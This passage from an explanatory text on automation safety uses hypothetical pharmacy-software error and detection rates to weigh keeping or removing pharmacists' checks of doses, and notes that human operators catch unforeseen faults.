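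The 40% bound is too high if detection could fall to 20%. Applying it to both versions of the pharmacy software is also misleading, because 60 wrong doses a month would then get through with the old version and 12 with the new one, making the upgrade look five times safer. A cautious comparison would use the low figure only for the new version and the measured 90% for the old one. Even assuming that pharmacists catch nothing is not always the worst case, because they may sometimes change a correct dose to a wrong one.

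Designers might instead remove the need for a human check, which is attractive if the automation is safe enough alone or if an independent automatic check would work better. With an error rate of 0.1% or less, the pharmacy software would be at least as safe as the old system without anyone checking it. At 0.2%, removing the pharmacists' check would increase the number of wrong doses reaching patients from 12 to 20 a month, so even a weak human check is worth keeping until there is a better replacement.

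People may also catch problems the designers did not foresee, as the Halden crews did when they disbelieved a stuck water-level gauge. If the pharmacy stops checking individual doses, somebody still has to update the drug data in the software and take over when it breaks down.
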